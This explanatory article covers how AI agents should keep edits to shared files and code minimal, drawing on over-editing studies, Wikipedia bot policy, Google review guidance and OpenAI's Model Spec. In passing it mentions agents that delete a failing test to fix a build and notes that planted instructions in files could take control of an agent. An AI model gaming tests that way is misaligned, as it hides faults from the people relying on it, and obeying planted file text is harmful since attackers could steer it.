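# Minimal changes by AI agents working on shared files and documents

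## What does it mean for an agent to make the smallest change that does the job?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a request, for example by reading and writing files or running commands. An agent asked about a mistake in a budget opens the file and changes the figures, whereas a chatbot explains the correction. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, draws a similar contrast, in which the user describes the result and the agent explores the files, plans the work and makes the changes. Meanwhile, the user can watch, redirect the agent or do something else.

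Agents often edit shared artifacts, which are files, documents, codebases or records that more than one person or agent reads and changes. While correcting one, an agent can also alter much that nobody mentioned. Many programmers think it should instead make the smallest change that does the job. They asked this of one another before they asked it of agents, so most of the vocabulary comes from software, but the idea applies just as well to a hiring plan or a wiki page.

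### Diffs, patches and review

A diff is the list of lines or characters that differ between two versions of a file. The name comes from a 1974 Unix program. Most comparison tools look for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, and they report every other line as a deletion or an insertion. By convention, a minus sign marks a line from the old version and a plus sign marks a line from the new one. There is no sign for a line that was slightly altered, so a line with one changed digit is listed as a deletion and an insertion. If the line breaks in a paragraph move, the whole paragraph can appear twice even though no words have changed.

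A patch is a set of changes that someone submits together to accomplish a task. The word comes from a Unix program, released in 1985, that applies a diff to an original file to produce the new version, so one programmer can send another just the changes. A pull request is a patch that its author offers for review before anyone merges it into a shared codebase. Google calls this a changelist, or CL, according to Harold's *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*.

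A pull request goes through tests and review before it is merged into the shared codebase. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. In review, another person reads the diff. At Google, a fellow engineer confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase must also approve it. Ordinary documents rarely get either check. Nobody writes tests for a project plan, and often the only review of an edit is a colleague noticing days later that a sentence looks odd.

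### One date in a shared plan

Suppose a museum is about to introduce an audio guide, and three people keep the plan in one document. The events manager looks after the first part, the press officer the second, and the volunteer coordinator the third.

```
Launch
The audio guide launches on 3 March. Staff hand out
headsets at the main entrance from 10 a.m.

Press
Invitations go out on 17 February, two weeks before
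launch. Journalists can try the guide that morning.

Staffing
Two extra volunteers help at the entrance on 3 March
and show visitors how to pair a headset.
```

The launch slips by a week. The events manager tells an agent that it has moved to 10 March and asks for a correction to the date in the Launch paragraph. The agent could change that date and stop:

```
- The audio guide launches on 3 March. Staff hand out
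+ The audio guide launches on 10 March. Staff hand out
```

The edit replaces one line and corrects the Launch paragraph, but it leaves the document inconsistent. The volunteers are still due to arrive on 3 March, and the document still says the invitations go out two weeks before the launch, although their date is now three weeks before it.

It could also change the two other places that depend on the date:

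```
- The audio guide launches on 3 March. Staff hand out
+ The audio guide launches on 10 March. Staff hand out

- Invitations go out on 17 February, two weeks before
+ Invitations go out on 24 February, two weeks before

- Two extra volunteers help at the entrance on 3 March
+ Two extra volunteers help at the entrance on 10 March
```

That makes three lines out and three in, and the plan agrees with itself again. Or the agent could rewrite the paragraph and reflow the page to a wider column:

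```
- The audio guide launches on 3 March. Staff hand out
- headsets at the main entrance from 10 a.m.
+ We are delighted to launch our new audio guide on 10 March! From 10 a.m.,
+ friendly staff will hand you a headset at the entrance.
```

- Invitations go out on 17 February, two weeks before
- launch. Journalists can try the guide that morning.
+ Invitations go out on 17 February, two weeks before launch. Journalists can
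+ try the guide that morning.

- Two extra volunteers help at the entrance on 3 March
- and show visitors how to pair a headset.
+ Two extra volunteers help at the entrance on 3 March and show visitors how
+ to pair a headset.
```

This diff includes every line of body text. The launch date is correct, but the edit dropped the word "main" from the first paragraph. That matters if the museum has two entrances, and a reader has to compare the old and new wording closely to notice it. The press officer and the volunteer coordinator each see their own section marked as changed, although its wording is the same. Although this is the largest of the edits, it leaves the plan as inconsistent as the smallest one did, because the two dates that depend on the launch are still wrong.

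Rewrites like this happen in code too. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave several leading models a short function with a bug in one line. Restoring that line is enough to pass all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions, handling for missing values and a routine to resample a curve. Its version also passed all five tests. Zhu and colleagues use the term *over-editing* for changing more than the request requires, even when the result works.

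### The norm and its two halves

The norm fits in one sentence: an agent should make the smallest edit that achieves the request. A minimal edit, more exactly, is a change that achieves the request and would fail it if anyone took any part away. (How to measure the size of an edit, and whether there is always one smallest edit, are harder questions than they look.)

The agent therefore has to fulfill the request and change nothing else. An agent that rewrites the whole plan fails the second requirement even if it gets all the dates right, while leaving the file untouched doesn't fulfill the request. In *Minimal but Complete*, joshka offers programmers a rule that covers both failures: a change that is too large hides risk, while one that is too small can leave reviewers with an unexplained half-step.

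Of the museum's three edits, the rewrite isn't minimal on any reading. Which of the other two is minimal depends on what the events manager asked for. Taken literally, the request concerns one paragraph, so the one-line edit is enough. But someone who announces that a launch has moved usually wants a plan that people can act on. If the request implies that the plan should stay consistent, the one-line edit isn't enough and the three-line edit is minimal, because removing any of its changes brings a contradiction back. So to judge whether an edit is minimal, a reviewer needs the request as well as the diff, and some view of what the person meant.

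The two dependent dates also differ from each other. The date under Staffing is a copy of the launch date, and it is hard to imagine wanting the volunteers a week early. The press officer chose the invitation date with the launch date in mind. If she has already sent the invitations, changing 17 February to 24 February would make the plan false, and the words that need changing are "two weeks before". An agent that can't tell whether she has sent them could change the Staffing date, leave the invitation date alone and mention it in its reply. That seems best here, though someone who reads the request more narrowly would want the agent to leave the Staffing date alone too.

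Software teams settle some of these cases by convention. *Small CLs*, Google's public guide to the size of code changes, recommends limiting each submission to one self-contained change and including new or updated tests with any change to a program's logic. By Google's convention, an agent that fixes a bug and adds a test for it has stayed within the request, even though the program would work without the test.

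In research on coding agents, tests often stand in for the request itself. Researchers call such a check an *oracle*: it decides whether a version of the artifact is acceptable. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, work through a small hypothetical case. A function that reads dates stops with an error when it receives empty text, and it should return an empty result instead. The agent's patch has four separate pieces:

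- the fix itself
- a guard against input of the wrong type
- a line that logs debugging output
- a new name for a local variable

The task's test fails if the fix is removed, but it still passes if any one of the other pieces is removed, so by that test they are all surplus. Goel and colleagues caution, however, that code the tests do not need may still serve the developer's intent. The type guard could plausibly be an example, though the debugging line almost certainly isn't.

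### Small diff, small effect, and staying within the request

People who call a change "minimal" may mean that its diff is small, that its effect is small, or that it stays within what someone asked for. These come apart easily. A small diff is a short list of changed lines. A small effect means that little changes in what a program does, or in what people do after reading a document. Staying within the request means doing what the person asked and leaving the rest alone. Here is how some possible edits to the museum's plan compare:

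| Edit | Diff | Effect | Within the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the launch date, on request | One line | The launch takes place on another day | Yes |
| Reflow the page while correcting the date | Nearly every line | The reflow changes nothing about the launch | The correction is, the reflow isn't |
| Change "10 a.m." to "9 a.m." unasked | One line | Staff start an hour earlier | No |
| Translate the plan into French, on request | Nearly every line | The arrangements stay the same | Yes |

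An agent following this norm makes the smallest diff that achieves the request. The norm doesn't limit the diff's effects, and in code a tiny diff can have a very large effect. Zhu and colleagues built 400 repair tasks by damaging working functions in one or two places and keeping only the damaged versions that failed their tests. In half of those tasks, the entire repair is an edit to one token, meaning a single name, number, operator or similar unit of code. Reversing one of those repairs would break the program with about the smallest diff possible. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to score effects directly with formulas called impact measures, and those scores need not agree with a count of changed lines.

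Line counts can also make a bad change look good. A guide from Phabricator, a code-review tool, gives the example of a programmer who splits a 1,000-line change into ten 100-line changes by picking lines at random. Each piece is short, but none of them makes sense, and the whole becomes harder to follow. The programmer should aim for low complexity, which line count often tracks but doesn't measure directly.

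Google also defines a small change by its focus and warns against judging size by line count alone. Its engineers should usually move or rename a class in one changelist and fix a bug in that class in another. They may include a small cleanup, such as a better local variable name, with the fix if the author and reviewer see no harm in it. So a Google reviewer might well accept the renamed variable in the date-reading example, even though the test doesn't require it and a strict reading of "change nothing else" would exclude it.

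### Why people want the norm, and why some resist it

One reason to keep changes small is to avoid disrupting other people's work. Osmani (2019) points out in *Avoid large pull requests* that a small pull request is less likely to conflict with what colleagues are doing. It also leaves alone choices whose reasons the agent cannot see, such as the word "main" in the museum's plan.

The other reason to keep a change small is that it is easier to check. Harold doubts that a reviewer would spot one reversed condition in a pull request that touches 40 files and does several things, whereas the same mistake is far more obvious in a change that does only one thing. Zhu and colleagues note that even an oversized rewrite that passes every test can leave a reviewer to work out what changed and whether it is safe.

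Critics of the norm worry mainly that it postpones deeper repairs. According to *Modifying Existing Code*, a chapter of a book on software design, developers who look for the smallest possible change add a special case or a dependency each time, making the design a little worse. In *The software industry*, Tailscale's chief executive, apenwarr (2026), thinks that limits on the size of pull requests mostly do good, but he warns that a mature product can get stuck in a design that only a larger change will improve.

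## What do existing rules tell agents to change and to leave alone?

People who edit shared work had to agree on limits long before AI agents arrived. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote rules for bots, which are programs that edit articles automatically, and Google wrote rules for its engineers. AI companies now write rules for their own models, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). These rules show what their writers want rather than what agents do, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

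### Wikipedia's rule on cosmetic edits

Wikipedia's bot policy (May 2024 version) requires a bot to be approved before it starts work. Its operator states precisely what it will do, and a group of experienced volunteers usually monitors a short trial. The approval covers only that task, so an operator who wants the bot to do something new usually has to apply again. Administrators can block a bot that strays from its approved task. The volunteers are strict because a bot can edit much faster than a person, each of its edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage.

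Even an approved bot shouldn't usually make an edit that is only cosmetic, meaning one that changes a page's source text but nothing that matters to readers or to the running of the site. In Wikipedia's markup language, `==History==` and `== History ==` produce the same heading. If a bot added those two spaces to 10,000 articles, readers would see no difference, but each edit would take up a line in a page's history and could appear on the watchlists that editors use to follow pages. The policy's stated reason is that such edits aren't worth the time people spend reviewing them. Wikimedia's *Source code for scripts.cosmetic_changes*, a program that does this kind of tidying, includes a warning that other users "might get angry".

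Wikipedia's rule comes close to banning formatting churn, meaning changes to spacing, line breaks, ordering or style that alter the diff but not the meaning. But editors judge an edit by its effect, so some edits that look like churn are allowed. Removing blank lines from a list counts as substantive, although the diff shows only white space, because it can change how the page looks or how a screen reader reads it. Adding a date to a "citation needed" tag also counts because it helps editors manage their backlog. Fixing an unclosed HTML tag counts too, even if browsers already display the page correctly.

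A bot may make cosmetic changes in an edit that also makes a substantive one. Editors can also agree to exempt a particular cosmetic change, as they often do when they want to retire a template and need a bot to replace it with its contents first. Under the policy, someone who finds an unwanted cosmetic edit should tell the bot's operator rather than simply undo it, because undoing it is another cosmetic edit.

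The same policy restricts some edits that do matter to readers. An unsupervised bot shouldn't correct spelling, grammar or punctuation, because the right correction depends on context. "Dr. Suess" is probably a misspelling of the children's author Dr. Seuss, but it could correctly refer to the chemist Hans Suess. An operator can get an exception by showing that the bot will make no false corrections. Editors can also agree to tolerate some errors, as they do with bots that remove vandalism.

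A modern language model could probably tell the two doctors apart in most articles, which weakens that reason for the restriction. But Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that a new guideline bars text generated by language models from both new and existing articles. Editors can still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. That exception would not cover an agent that polished a stranger's paragraph while fixing a date.

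### Google's rule of one change at a time

Google's guide, in a copy from June 2026, asks for one self-contained change per submission. It gives 100 lines as a usually reasonable size and 1,000 as usually too large, though the reviewer decides. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers can reject a change just for being too large. The guide advises engineers who are unsure to make the change smaller than seems necessary, because they know the code they have just written and the reviewer often has no context.

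Google advises keeping bug fixes separate from refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), but allows small cleanups alongside a fix. The software engineer Kent Beck makes no such exception in *Structure & Behavior PRs*. He says programmers should never mix structural and behavioral changes in one pull request, and he wants each request labeled so that reviewers know which to expect.

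Google's rule is nearly the reverse of Wikipedia's. A Wikipedia bot should tidy only as part of a substantive edit, whereas a Google engineer should generally submit anything beyond a small cleanup separately. Both rules are meant to save other people's attention, but checking works differently in each place. Wikipedia editors see a stream of edits that are already live, so every additional edit is another interruption. A Google reviewer has to understand a whole submission before approving it, and unrelated changes make that harder. A patch that contains only formatting could therefore be welcome at Google but a nuisance on Wikipedia, so an agent needs to know where it is working.

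### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on the three later updates, the latest from August 2026, list no change to the limits on what an agent may do, but they also mention small edits without specifying them.

The central idea is an agreed scope, which OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025 version) defines as a shared understanding of which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. A side effect is a consequence of an agent's action that the request did not call for. The user and the model can agree on a scope in conversation. For example, when a user asks for a business trip to London, the model first lists the flights, the hotel and a $4,000 budget, and it books nothing until the user agrees.

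A product's design can also set the scope. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has allowed ChatGPT to change code directly and asks it to fix a memory leak in an image-processing function. (A leak occurs when a program fails to release memory it no longer needs.) The model makes the function release a temporary image after use and reports the change. It doesn't ask for permission because the user has already given it in the settings, and OpenAI describes no other changes.

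OpenAI says the model has to stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to benefit the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should explain this and ask. Under this rule, an agent couldn't justify an unrequested rewrite by saying it made the file better. OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything without reading it.

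How much an agent should change still depends on what the request means. OpenAI wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, including the likely preferences of third parties. But a model may not pursue a goal unless the instructions state it or logically require it. For example, a model may advise someone on a dispute with a colleague, but it may not message the colleague on its own initiative. By that test, the new launch date in the museum's plan arguably requires the agent to change the volunteers' date but not the invitations. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same balance, in which an agent fills in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects.

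Even within the agreed scope, the model should minimize side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's examples of side effects include deleting a user's files and modifying external documents. The model should prefer methods that are easy to undo and that disrupt the user and other people as little as possible. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead.

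These rules limit what an edit does more than how many lines it changes. They may also protect a shared file less than an inbox, because many shared-file systems keep old versions, which makes almost any edit reversible. The rewrite that dropped the word "main" from the museum's plan is easy to undo, but someone has to notice the missing word first. OpenAI's other aim, to avoid lasting outcomes that the user didn't intend, fits this case better.

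### When the agent notices an unrelated fault

Suppose the agent correcting the launch date sees a misspelled word in the press officer's section. It could fix the word, report it or ignore it.

A Wikipedia bot approved only to update dates would have to leave a misspelled word alone, because correcting it isn't the bot's task and because spelling needs human attention. Google's exception for small cleanups would let an engineer correct the word in the same submission. A model following the Model Spec would have to decide whether the correction falls within the agreed scope. If it doesn't, the model should ask first, although a question about one misspelled word is a trivial interruption of the kind OpenAI wants to avoid.

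Mentioning the fault in the reply seems the best default. It takes the events manager a few seconds to read, leaves the press officer's text as it was, and doesn't delay the correction to the date. Reporting a serious fault is also better than ignoring it. For example, an agent asked to fix a memory leak should report a function it finds that deletes customers' records by mistake.

But a report can be an unrequested edit if the agent puts it in the file. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an unsupervised bot generally shouldn't tag a phrase as vague or evasive, because that judgment depends on context, as spelling corrections do. By the same reasoning, an agent that adds a code comment about a suspected bug has changed the file for everyone who reads it. The reply to the user or the pull request description is a better place for the warning.

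### Who can approve a larger change

All of these rules allow a broad rewrite if the right people agree to it first, but the rules differ on who those people are.

At Google, an engineer who thinks a change has to be large should first look for ways to split it, ask teammates for ideas, and consider whether doing a separate refactoring first would help. If none of this works, which should be extremely rare, the engineer should get the reviewers' consent before writing the change. Some changes do have to be large. A Google handout gives the example of changing the type of input that a widely used function accepts, which can mean editing dozens of files at once. Such a change can still be focused, because every edit serves the same purpose.

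On Wikipedia, a bot's operator needs evidence that the community agrees to the task, and the bot policy encourages operators to notify the people whose area the bot will affect. When only a few editors agreed to a task on a page that hardly anyone reads, it often led to trouble once others found out.

Under the Model Spec, the original user or developer approves a wider scope. That is enough for a private file, but in the museum's shared plan, the events manager could approve a rewrite of the press officer's section without her knowledge. OpenAI tells its models to consider other people's preferences and to disrupt them as little as possible, but this doesn't give the press officer a veto. Mandatory review, which some codebases have, would give her a chance to object before the change took effect. The museum's plan has no such step, so more depends on the agent's restraint.

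### When a project's own guide asks for more

Some software projects keep instructions for agents in a file, often named AGENTS.md. If that file requires contributors to reformat every file they touch, an agent asked for a one-line fix cannot both follow the instructions and make the smallest possible diff.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model by default treats text it finds in files as information, not instructions. Otherwise, anyone who could plant a sentence in a file could take control of the agent. But users can pass on some of their authority without saying so. When someone asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. It should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects.

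On that reading, the reformatting would usually count as part of the request, even though the user never mentioned it. If the user had asked the agent to change one line and nothing else, that instruction should take priority, because the file has only the authority that the user gives it. The case is less clear when colleagues are editing the same file, since reformatting it could disrupt their work. Wikipedia partly addresses this problem by letting editors mark a page as undergoing a major edit, and cleanup bots may then avoid the page until two hours after its last change.

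An agent could often satisfy both the project's guide and Google's preference for separate changes by submitting the reformatting first and then the fix. On Wikipedia, it would have to combine them, because the reformatting alone would be a cosmetic edit. Many shared documents have no guide. OpenAI's sections on scope and side effects don't mention formatting, but they tell the model to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective, which suggests that an agent with no other instructions should leave the formatting as it is.

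## How is the size of a change measured, and is there always one smallest change?

Few of these rules include a way to measure an edit. Google's guide gives rough line counts and warns against relying on them alone. Researchers who compare thousands of edits need a number for each one, and that number depends heavily on what they count.

Take the body of a short function that should add up a list of numbers:

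```
total = 0
for x in items:
    total = total - x
return total
```

A function that should add numbers turns 2 and 3 into −5 because somebody typed a minus sign instead of a plus sign. An agent could change only the sign. It could also rename the variable `total`, make the function skip missing values, or replace the whole body with `return sum(items)`, which uses Python's built-in addition function. All these versions pass a test that expects 5.

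### Lines

The simplest measure is the number of lines that a diff marks as deleted or inserted. Restoring the plus sign deletes one line and inserts one, so the total is two. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a study of patches that are longer than necessary, reports a total and a net figure. A net figure normally means insertions minus deletions. It shows whether a file is growing, but it can miss a rewrite, since a patch that replaces 50 lines with 50 others has a net change of zero. For part of their training data, Luo and colleagues use the code consistency rate, the share of lines that an edit preserves. Restoring the plus sign preserves three of the four lines, or 75%, and `return sum(items)` preserves none.

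Line counts also depend on layout. If the agent's editor saves the file with another operating system's line endings, the diff can show all four lines as deleted and reinserted, even though the only visible change is the new plus sign. In a 2,000-line file, the same mistake raises the count from two to 4,000.

### Tokens

Zhu and colleagues count tokens instead. They strip comments and formatting from both versions first, so different line endings add nothing to the score. They then compute the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one inserted letter, so the distance is 1. Because the units are tokens, replacing a long variable name adds no more to the distance than replacing a short one.

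To compare functions of different lengths, they divide this distance by the number of tokens in the longer version. The result, d, runs from 0 for identical code to 1 for code with nothing in common. They also know one small repair for every task, because they created each fault by damaging a working function. They can therefore subtract the size of that repair from the size of the model's:

```
E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)
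```

Here C is the faulty code, G is the known repair, M is the model's repair and E is the excess distance. E is 0 when the model's edit is the same size as the known repair, and it rises as the model changes more.

Suppose the model restores the plus sign and also skips missing values:

```
total = 0
for x in items:
    if x is not None:
        total = total + x
return total
```

The calculation goes as follows:

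1. The faulty version has 15 tokens. The known repair substitutes one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/15, or about 0.067.
2. The model substitutes the same token and inserts six more: `if`, `x`, `is`, `not`, `None` and a colon. That makes seven edits. The model's version has 21 tokens, so d(M, C) = 7/21, or about 0.333.
3. The excess distance is 1/3 − 1/15 = 4/15, or about 0.27.

The benchmark's functions are longer than this one, with a median of 102 tokens. In a function of that length with the same one-token fault, the same six tokens would score only about 0.055. The measure gives the share of a function that the model changed, so a small addition to a short function can score higher than a larger addition to a long one.

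The excess can also be negative, because the known repair isn't always the smallest. Suppose damage in two places has turned `count >= 1` into `count > 2`. Undoing the damage takes two substitutions. Changing the 2 to a 0 takes only one, and for whole numbers `count > 0` means the same as the original. When Zhu and colleagues tested models on kinds of damage absent from the training data, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the known repair. A high excess can also come from a valid alternative fix. In a blind check of 100 correct repairs with high scores, their annotator judged 17 to be such fixes.

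### Structure

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together, with each expression as a node and its components as the nodes beneath it. A tool can compare two trees by counting the nodes that one would have to add, remove or relabel to get the other. This ignores most matters of layout. For example, a formatting program might turn the line

```
send(invoice, customer, due_date)
```

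into

```
send(
    invoice,
    customer,
    due_date,
)
```

The diff shows one deletion and five insertions. In a plain token count, the two versions differ only by the comma after `due_date`. The syntax tree is unchanged, because Python ignores that comma. So the size of this edit is six lines, one token or zero, depending on the measure. Goel and colleagues use the tree to recognize formatting churn in Python files. They class an edit as having no effect on meaning if it leaves the tree unchanged, apart from embedded documentation.

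Zhu and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with line and tree distances to see whether measuring in tokens had affected the result. All three measures ranked four training methods in the same order, and the token scores of individual repairs correlated at about 0.91 with the scores from each alternative. This suggests that the choice of measure matters little for small, self-contained programs. It is weaker evidence about large shared files, where an agent can reformat far more code that it had no reason to touch.

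They rejected CodeBLEU, a common score for generated code that is based partly on how many short runs of tokens two programs share. In two cases they show, o4-mini made the smaller edit by token count but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated the rewrites as more minimal because each renamed variable breaks up every run of tokens that contains it, while the rewrites left longer stretches intact.

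A short edit can still make code harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also measure added cognitive complexity, which is the model's score minus the known repair's. A program's score rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when one sits inside another. In the example, the loop earns one point, and a check inside it to skip missing values adds two.

Here are all the repairs to the faulty function:

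| Repair | Lines deleted and inserted | Token edits | Excess distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the plus sign | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore it and change the line endings | 4 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore it and rename `total` | 3 and 3 | 5 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Restore it and skip missing values | 1 and 2 | 7 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Replace the body with `return sum(items)` | 4 and 1 | 14 | 0.87 | −1 |

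Which repair is largest depends on the measure. The repair with new line endings changes the most lines but has no excess distance. Renaming the variable and skipping missing values have the same excess distance, although only skipping missing values changes what the function does. The original would stop with an error at a missing value, whereas the new version returns a total that may be incomplete. Excess distance measures departure from the existing code, which can be an improvement. The repair with the highest excess distance is `return sum(items)`, which many programmers would consider the best code in the table.

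### Removing pieces to see which are needed

None of these measures shows whether the extra changes serve a purpose. Goel and colleagues test this directly. They split a patch into pieces, undo one piece at a time and rerun the task's tests. A piece is needed if the tests fail without it. The necessity precision, or NP, is the share of needed pieces:

```
NP = needed pieces / all pieces
```

Goel and colleagues give the example of a patch to a date-reading function, `parse_date`. The test requires the fix for empty text but not the type guard, the debugging log or the new variable name, so one piece in four is needed and NP = 1/4. The method can be used on real codebases because nobody has to know the smallest repair in advance. The benchmark discards the agent's changes to test files before grading, so undoing an added test can't affect the result. For this reason, the researchers rely mainly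 on a version of the score that covers only code.

The score depends on how Goel and colleagues divide a patch into pieces. A piece is a continuous block of changed lines, and they merge two blocks if at most one unchanged line separates them. By that rule, every repair in the table of measures is a single piece. Undoing that piece brings back the fault, so each repair scores a perfect 1, including the one that replaces the whole body. Half of the developers' patches in the study's main benchmark also have only one piece of code. The ranking of the models barely changed when Goel and colleagues left out single-piece patches or weighted each piece by its number of lines, so their comparison of models seems sound. But a high score for one patch means little if the patch is one large block.

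Undoing pieces one at a time can also overcount or undercount the pieces that are needed. If an agent renames a variable in two distant parts of a file, undoing either part leaves mismatched names and breaks the program, so both parts count as needed, even though the agent could have left the old name alone. Or the agent might handle empty text twice, once in `parse_date` and once in the code that calls it. If the test goes through that calling code, it passes with either one of the fixes removed, so both count as unneeded, but it fails with both removed.

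Delta debugging avoids the second mistake. This family of methods, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, removes parts of a patch or an input for as long as a chosen property still holds. Each removal starts from what the previous ones left, so once one of the two fixes for empty text is deleted, the other becomes necessary and stays. The process requires many test runs, which Luo and colleagues consider impractical for repairing software on a large scale.

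### Three meanings of "minimal"

Goel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a patch can be minimal:

| Notion | Meaning | Cost of establishing it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | No acceptable patch has fewer pieces | A search through combinations of edits, which grows exponentially | Infeasible for a whole codebase |
| 1-minimal | Removing any single piece makes the patch unacceptable | One test run per piece to check | Depends on how one divides the patch and on how its pieces interact |
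| Semantic minimum | No smaller change in meaning satisfies the specification | A written specification and a program that solves logical constraints | Few projects have such a specification |

Checking whether a patch of 20 pieces is 1-minimal takes 20 test runs. Testing every combination of those pieces to find the smallest one that works would take more than a million runs, or about two years at a minute per run. Even that search would cover only the edits the agent wrote, and a smaller repair might use an edit it never tried.

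A patch has NP = 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal. But a 1-minimal patch need not be the smallest, so an agent can produce an edit with nothing left to remove and still miss a shorter one. In the `count > 2` example, if each token counts as one piece, undoing the damage is 1-minimal, because making only one of its two substitutions leaves a line that wrongly rejects a count of 1. The one-token repair, `count > 0`, is smaller.

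All three notions depend on the oracle, the check for whether a result is acceptable. If the team adds a test for input of the wrong type, the guard in `parse_date` could become necessary, and the same patch would then score 2/4. If the only test is the one for empty text, a function that returns an empty result for every input also passes, and it might well be the global minimum. Luo and colleagues therefore treat passing tests as a sign that a patch is plausible, not as proof that it is correct.

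The choice of oracle can have a large effect. Using only the benchmark's tests, Goel and colleagues found that 33% of the pieces of code in developers' patches were unneeded. They then built a stronger oracle. For each apparently unneeded piece, a language model wrote short programs that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran these programs on the full patch, on the patch without the piece and on the developer's version. They counted the piece as needed if removing it changed the results and the developer's version behaved like the full patch. With this oracle, only 3% of the developers' pieces counted as unneeded.

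The stronger oracle catches behavior that the tests miss, but its design favors developers. It compares an agent's patch with someone else's solution and a developer's patch with itself, so almost any piece of a developer's patch that affects behavior counts as needed. Switching from the tests to this oracle reverses the study's finding on whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code.

### When two minimal repairs disagree

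Even with a perfect check and an agreed measure, there may be several smallest changes. Database researchers have studied this problem since Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, asked what one can reliably learn from data that breaks its own rules. Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, illustrates it with a table of suppliers in which every supplier number should be unique:

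| Number | Name | Status | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Smith | 20 | London |
| S2 | Jones | 10 | Paris |
| S2 | Jones | 15 | Paris |

Deleting either of the last two rows makes the table satisfy the rule again. Both repairs remove one row, and neither removes more than necessary. But one leaves Jones with a status of 10 and the other with 15, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

Repairs can also be minimal in one sense and not in another. An example of Wijsen's, with volunteers and shifts in place of his letters, has a rota that allows one volunteer per shift and one shift per volunteer:

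| Volunteer | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ana | Monday |
| Ben | Monday |
| Ben | Tuesday |

Deleting only Ben's Monday shift solves both problems. Deleting the other two rows also solves them, and restoring either row would create a clash. So both repairs are 1-minimal, but only the first makes the fewest changes. If Ben has already promised to work on Monday, the larger repair is the right one. Some database researchers let users record such preferences, which can then take priority over the number of changes.

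Sometimes an agent must choose between deleting and adding. If a report refers to an appendix that doesn't exist, the agent could delete the reference or write the appendix. Wijsen notes that someone who believes a database's errors come mostly from missing facts might keep deletions to a minimum, which would favor adding over deleting. That belief has to come from knowing how the data went wrong, because it can't be worked out by counting changes.

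The museum's plan contains the same kind of tie. Moving the invitations from 17 to 24 February and changing "two" to "three" in "two weeks before launch" each take one substitution, so an agent can't choose between them by counting changes.

Permanently cleaning a database forces arbitrary choices like these, according to *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012). The approach that began with Arenas and colleagues avoids them by leaving the data unchanged and accepting only the answers that hold in every minimal repair. If the only repairs of the supplier table are the two deletions, it is safe to say that Jones has a lower status than Smith, but not that his status is 10. An agent could work similarly. Every sensible repair of the museum's plan changes the volunteers' date, so the agent can make that edit and only report the conflict over the invitations. The drawback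 is that the plan stays inconsistent until somebody answers.

### Least change and least surprise

People often keep two linked artifacts, such as a software design and the tests for it, and a change to one can require a change to the other. Researchers call a program that restores consistency between them a bidirectional transformation. There are usually many ways to carry a change across, and *Composing Least-change Lenses* argues that users may avoid such programs if they can't predict which way the program will use. As a remedy, it discusses a principle of least change. Lambert Meertens had proposed in an unpublished 1998 paper that the program "should change no more than is needed to restore the constraint".

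Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues (2017), in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations*, examine whether this principle can settle what the program should do. They accept its simplest case, which they call being hippocratic, where the program changes nothing if the two artifacts already agree. For other cases, they consider a strict rule. Someone chooses how to measure the distance between versions of an artifact, and the program must pick a consistent version as close as possible to the old one. They find four problems with this rule.

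The choice of distance measure is partly arbitrary. In one example, the first of two pots must contain a pebble, but only the second does. Creating a new pebble changes one pot, while moving the existing pebble changes both. If pebbles are hard to create and easy to move, the move is arguably the smaller change. The same problem arises with software editors, since a change that takes a single command in one editor may take many manual steps in another.

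The nearest consistent version may also be one that nobody wants. Suppose a design labels certain classes (units of a program) as "persistent", and every class with that label must have matching tests. A developer changes the tests for one class to use a different type of number. The tool that keeps the design and tests consistent should probably update the design to match. But removing the label would be a smaller edit, and the rule would then no longer apply to that class. An AI agent takes the same kind of shortcut when it deletes a failing test to fix a build.

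Several consistent versions may be equally close, and one research tool that Cheney and colleagues discuss offers the user all of them. Finding a closest version can also be very slow. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Cheney and colleagues also doubt that size is the right thing to minimize, because two changes of the same size can disrupt people to different degrees. Developers, for example, will probably mind a change to a part they know well, or regard as their own, more than a change to a placeholder. Cheney and colleagues therefore prefer a principle of least surprise, under which a small change by one person should cause only a small change for another.

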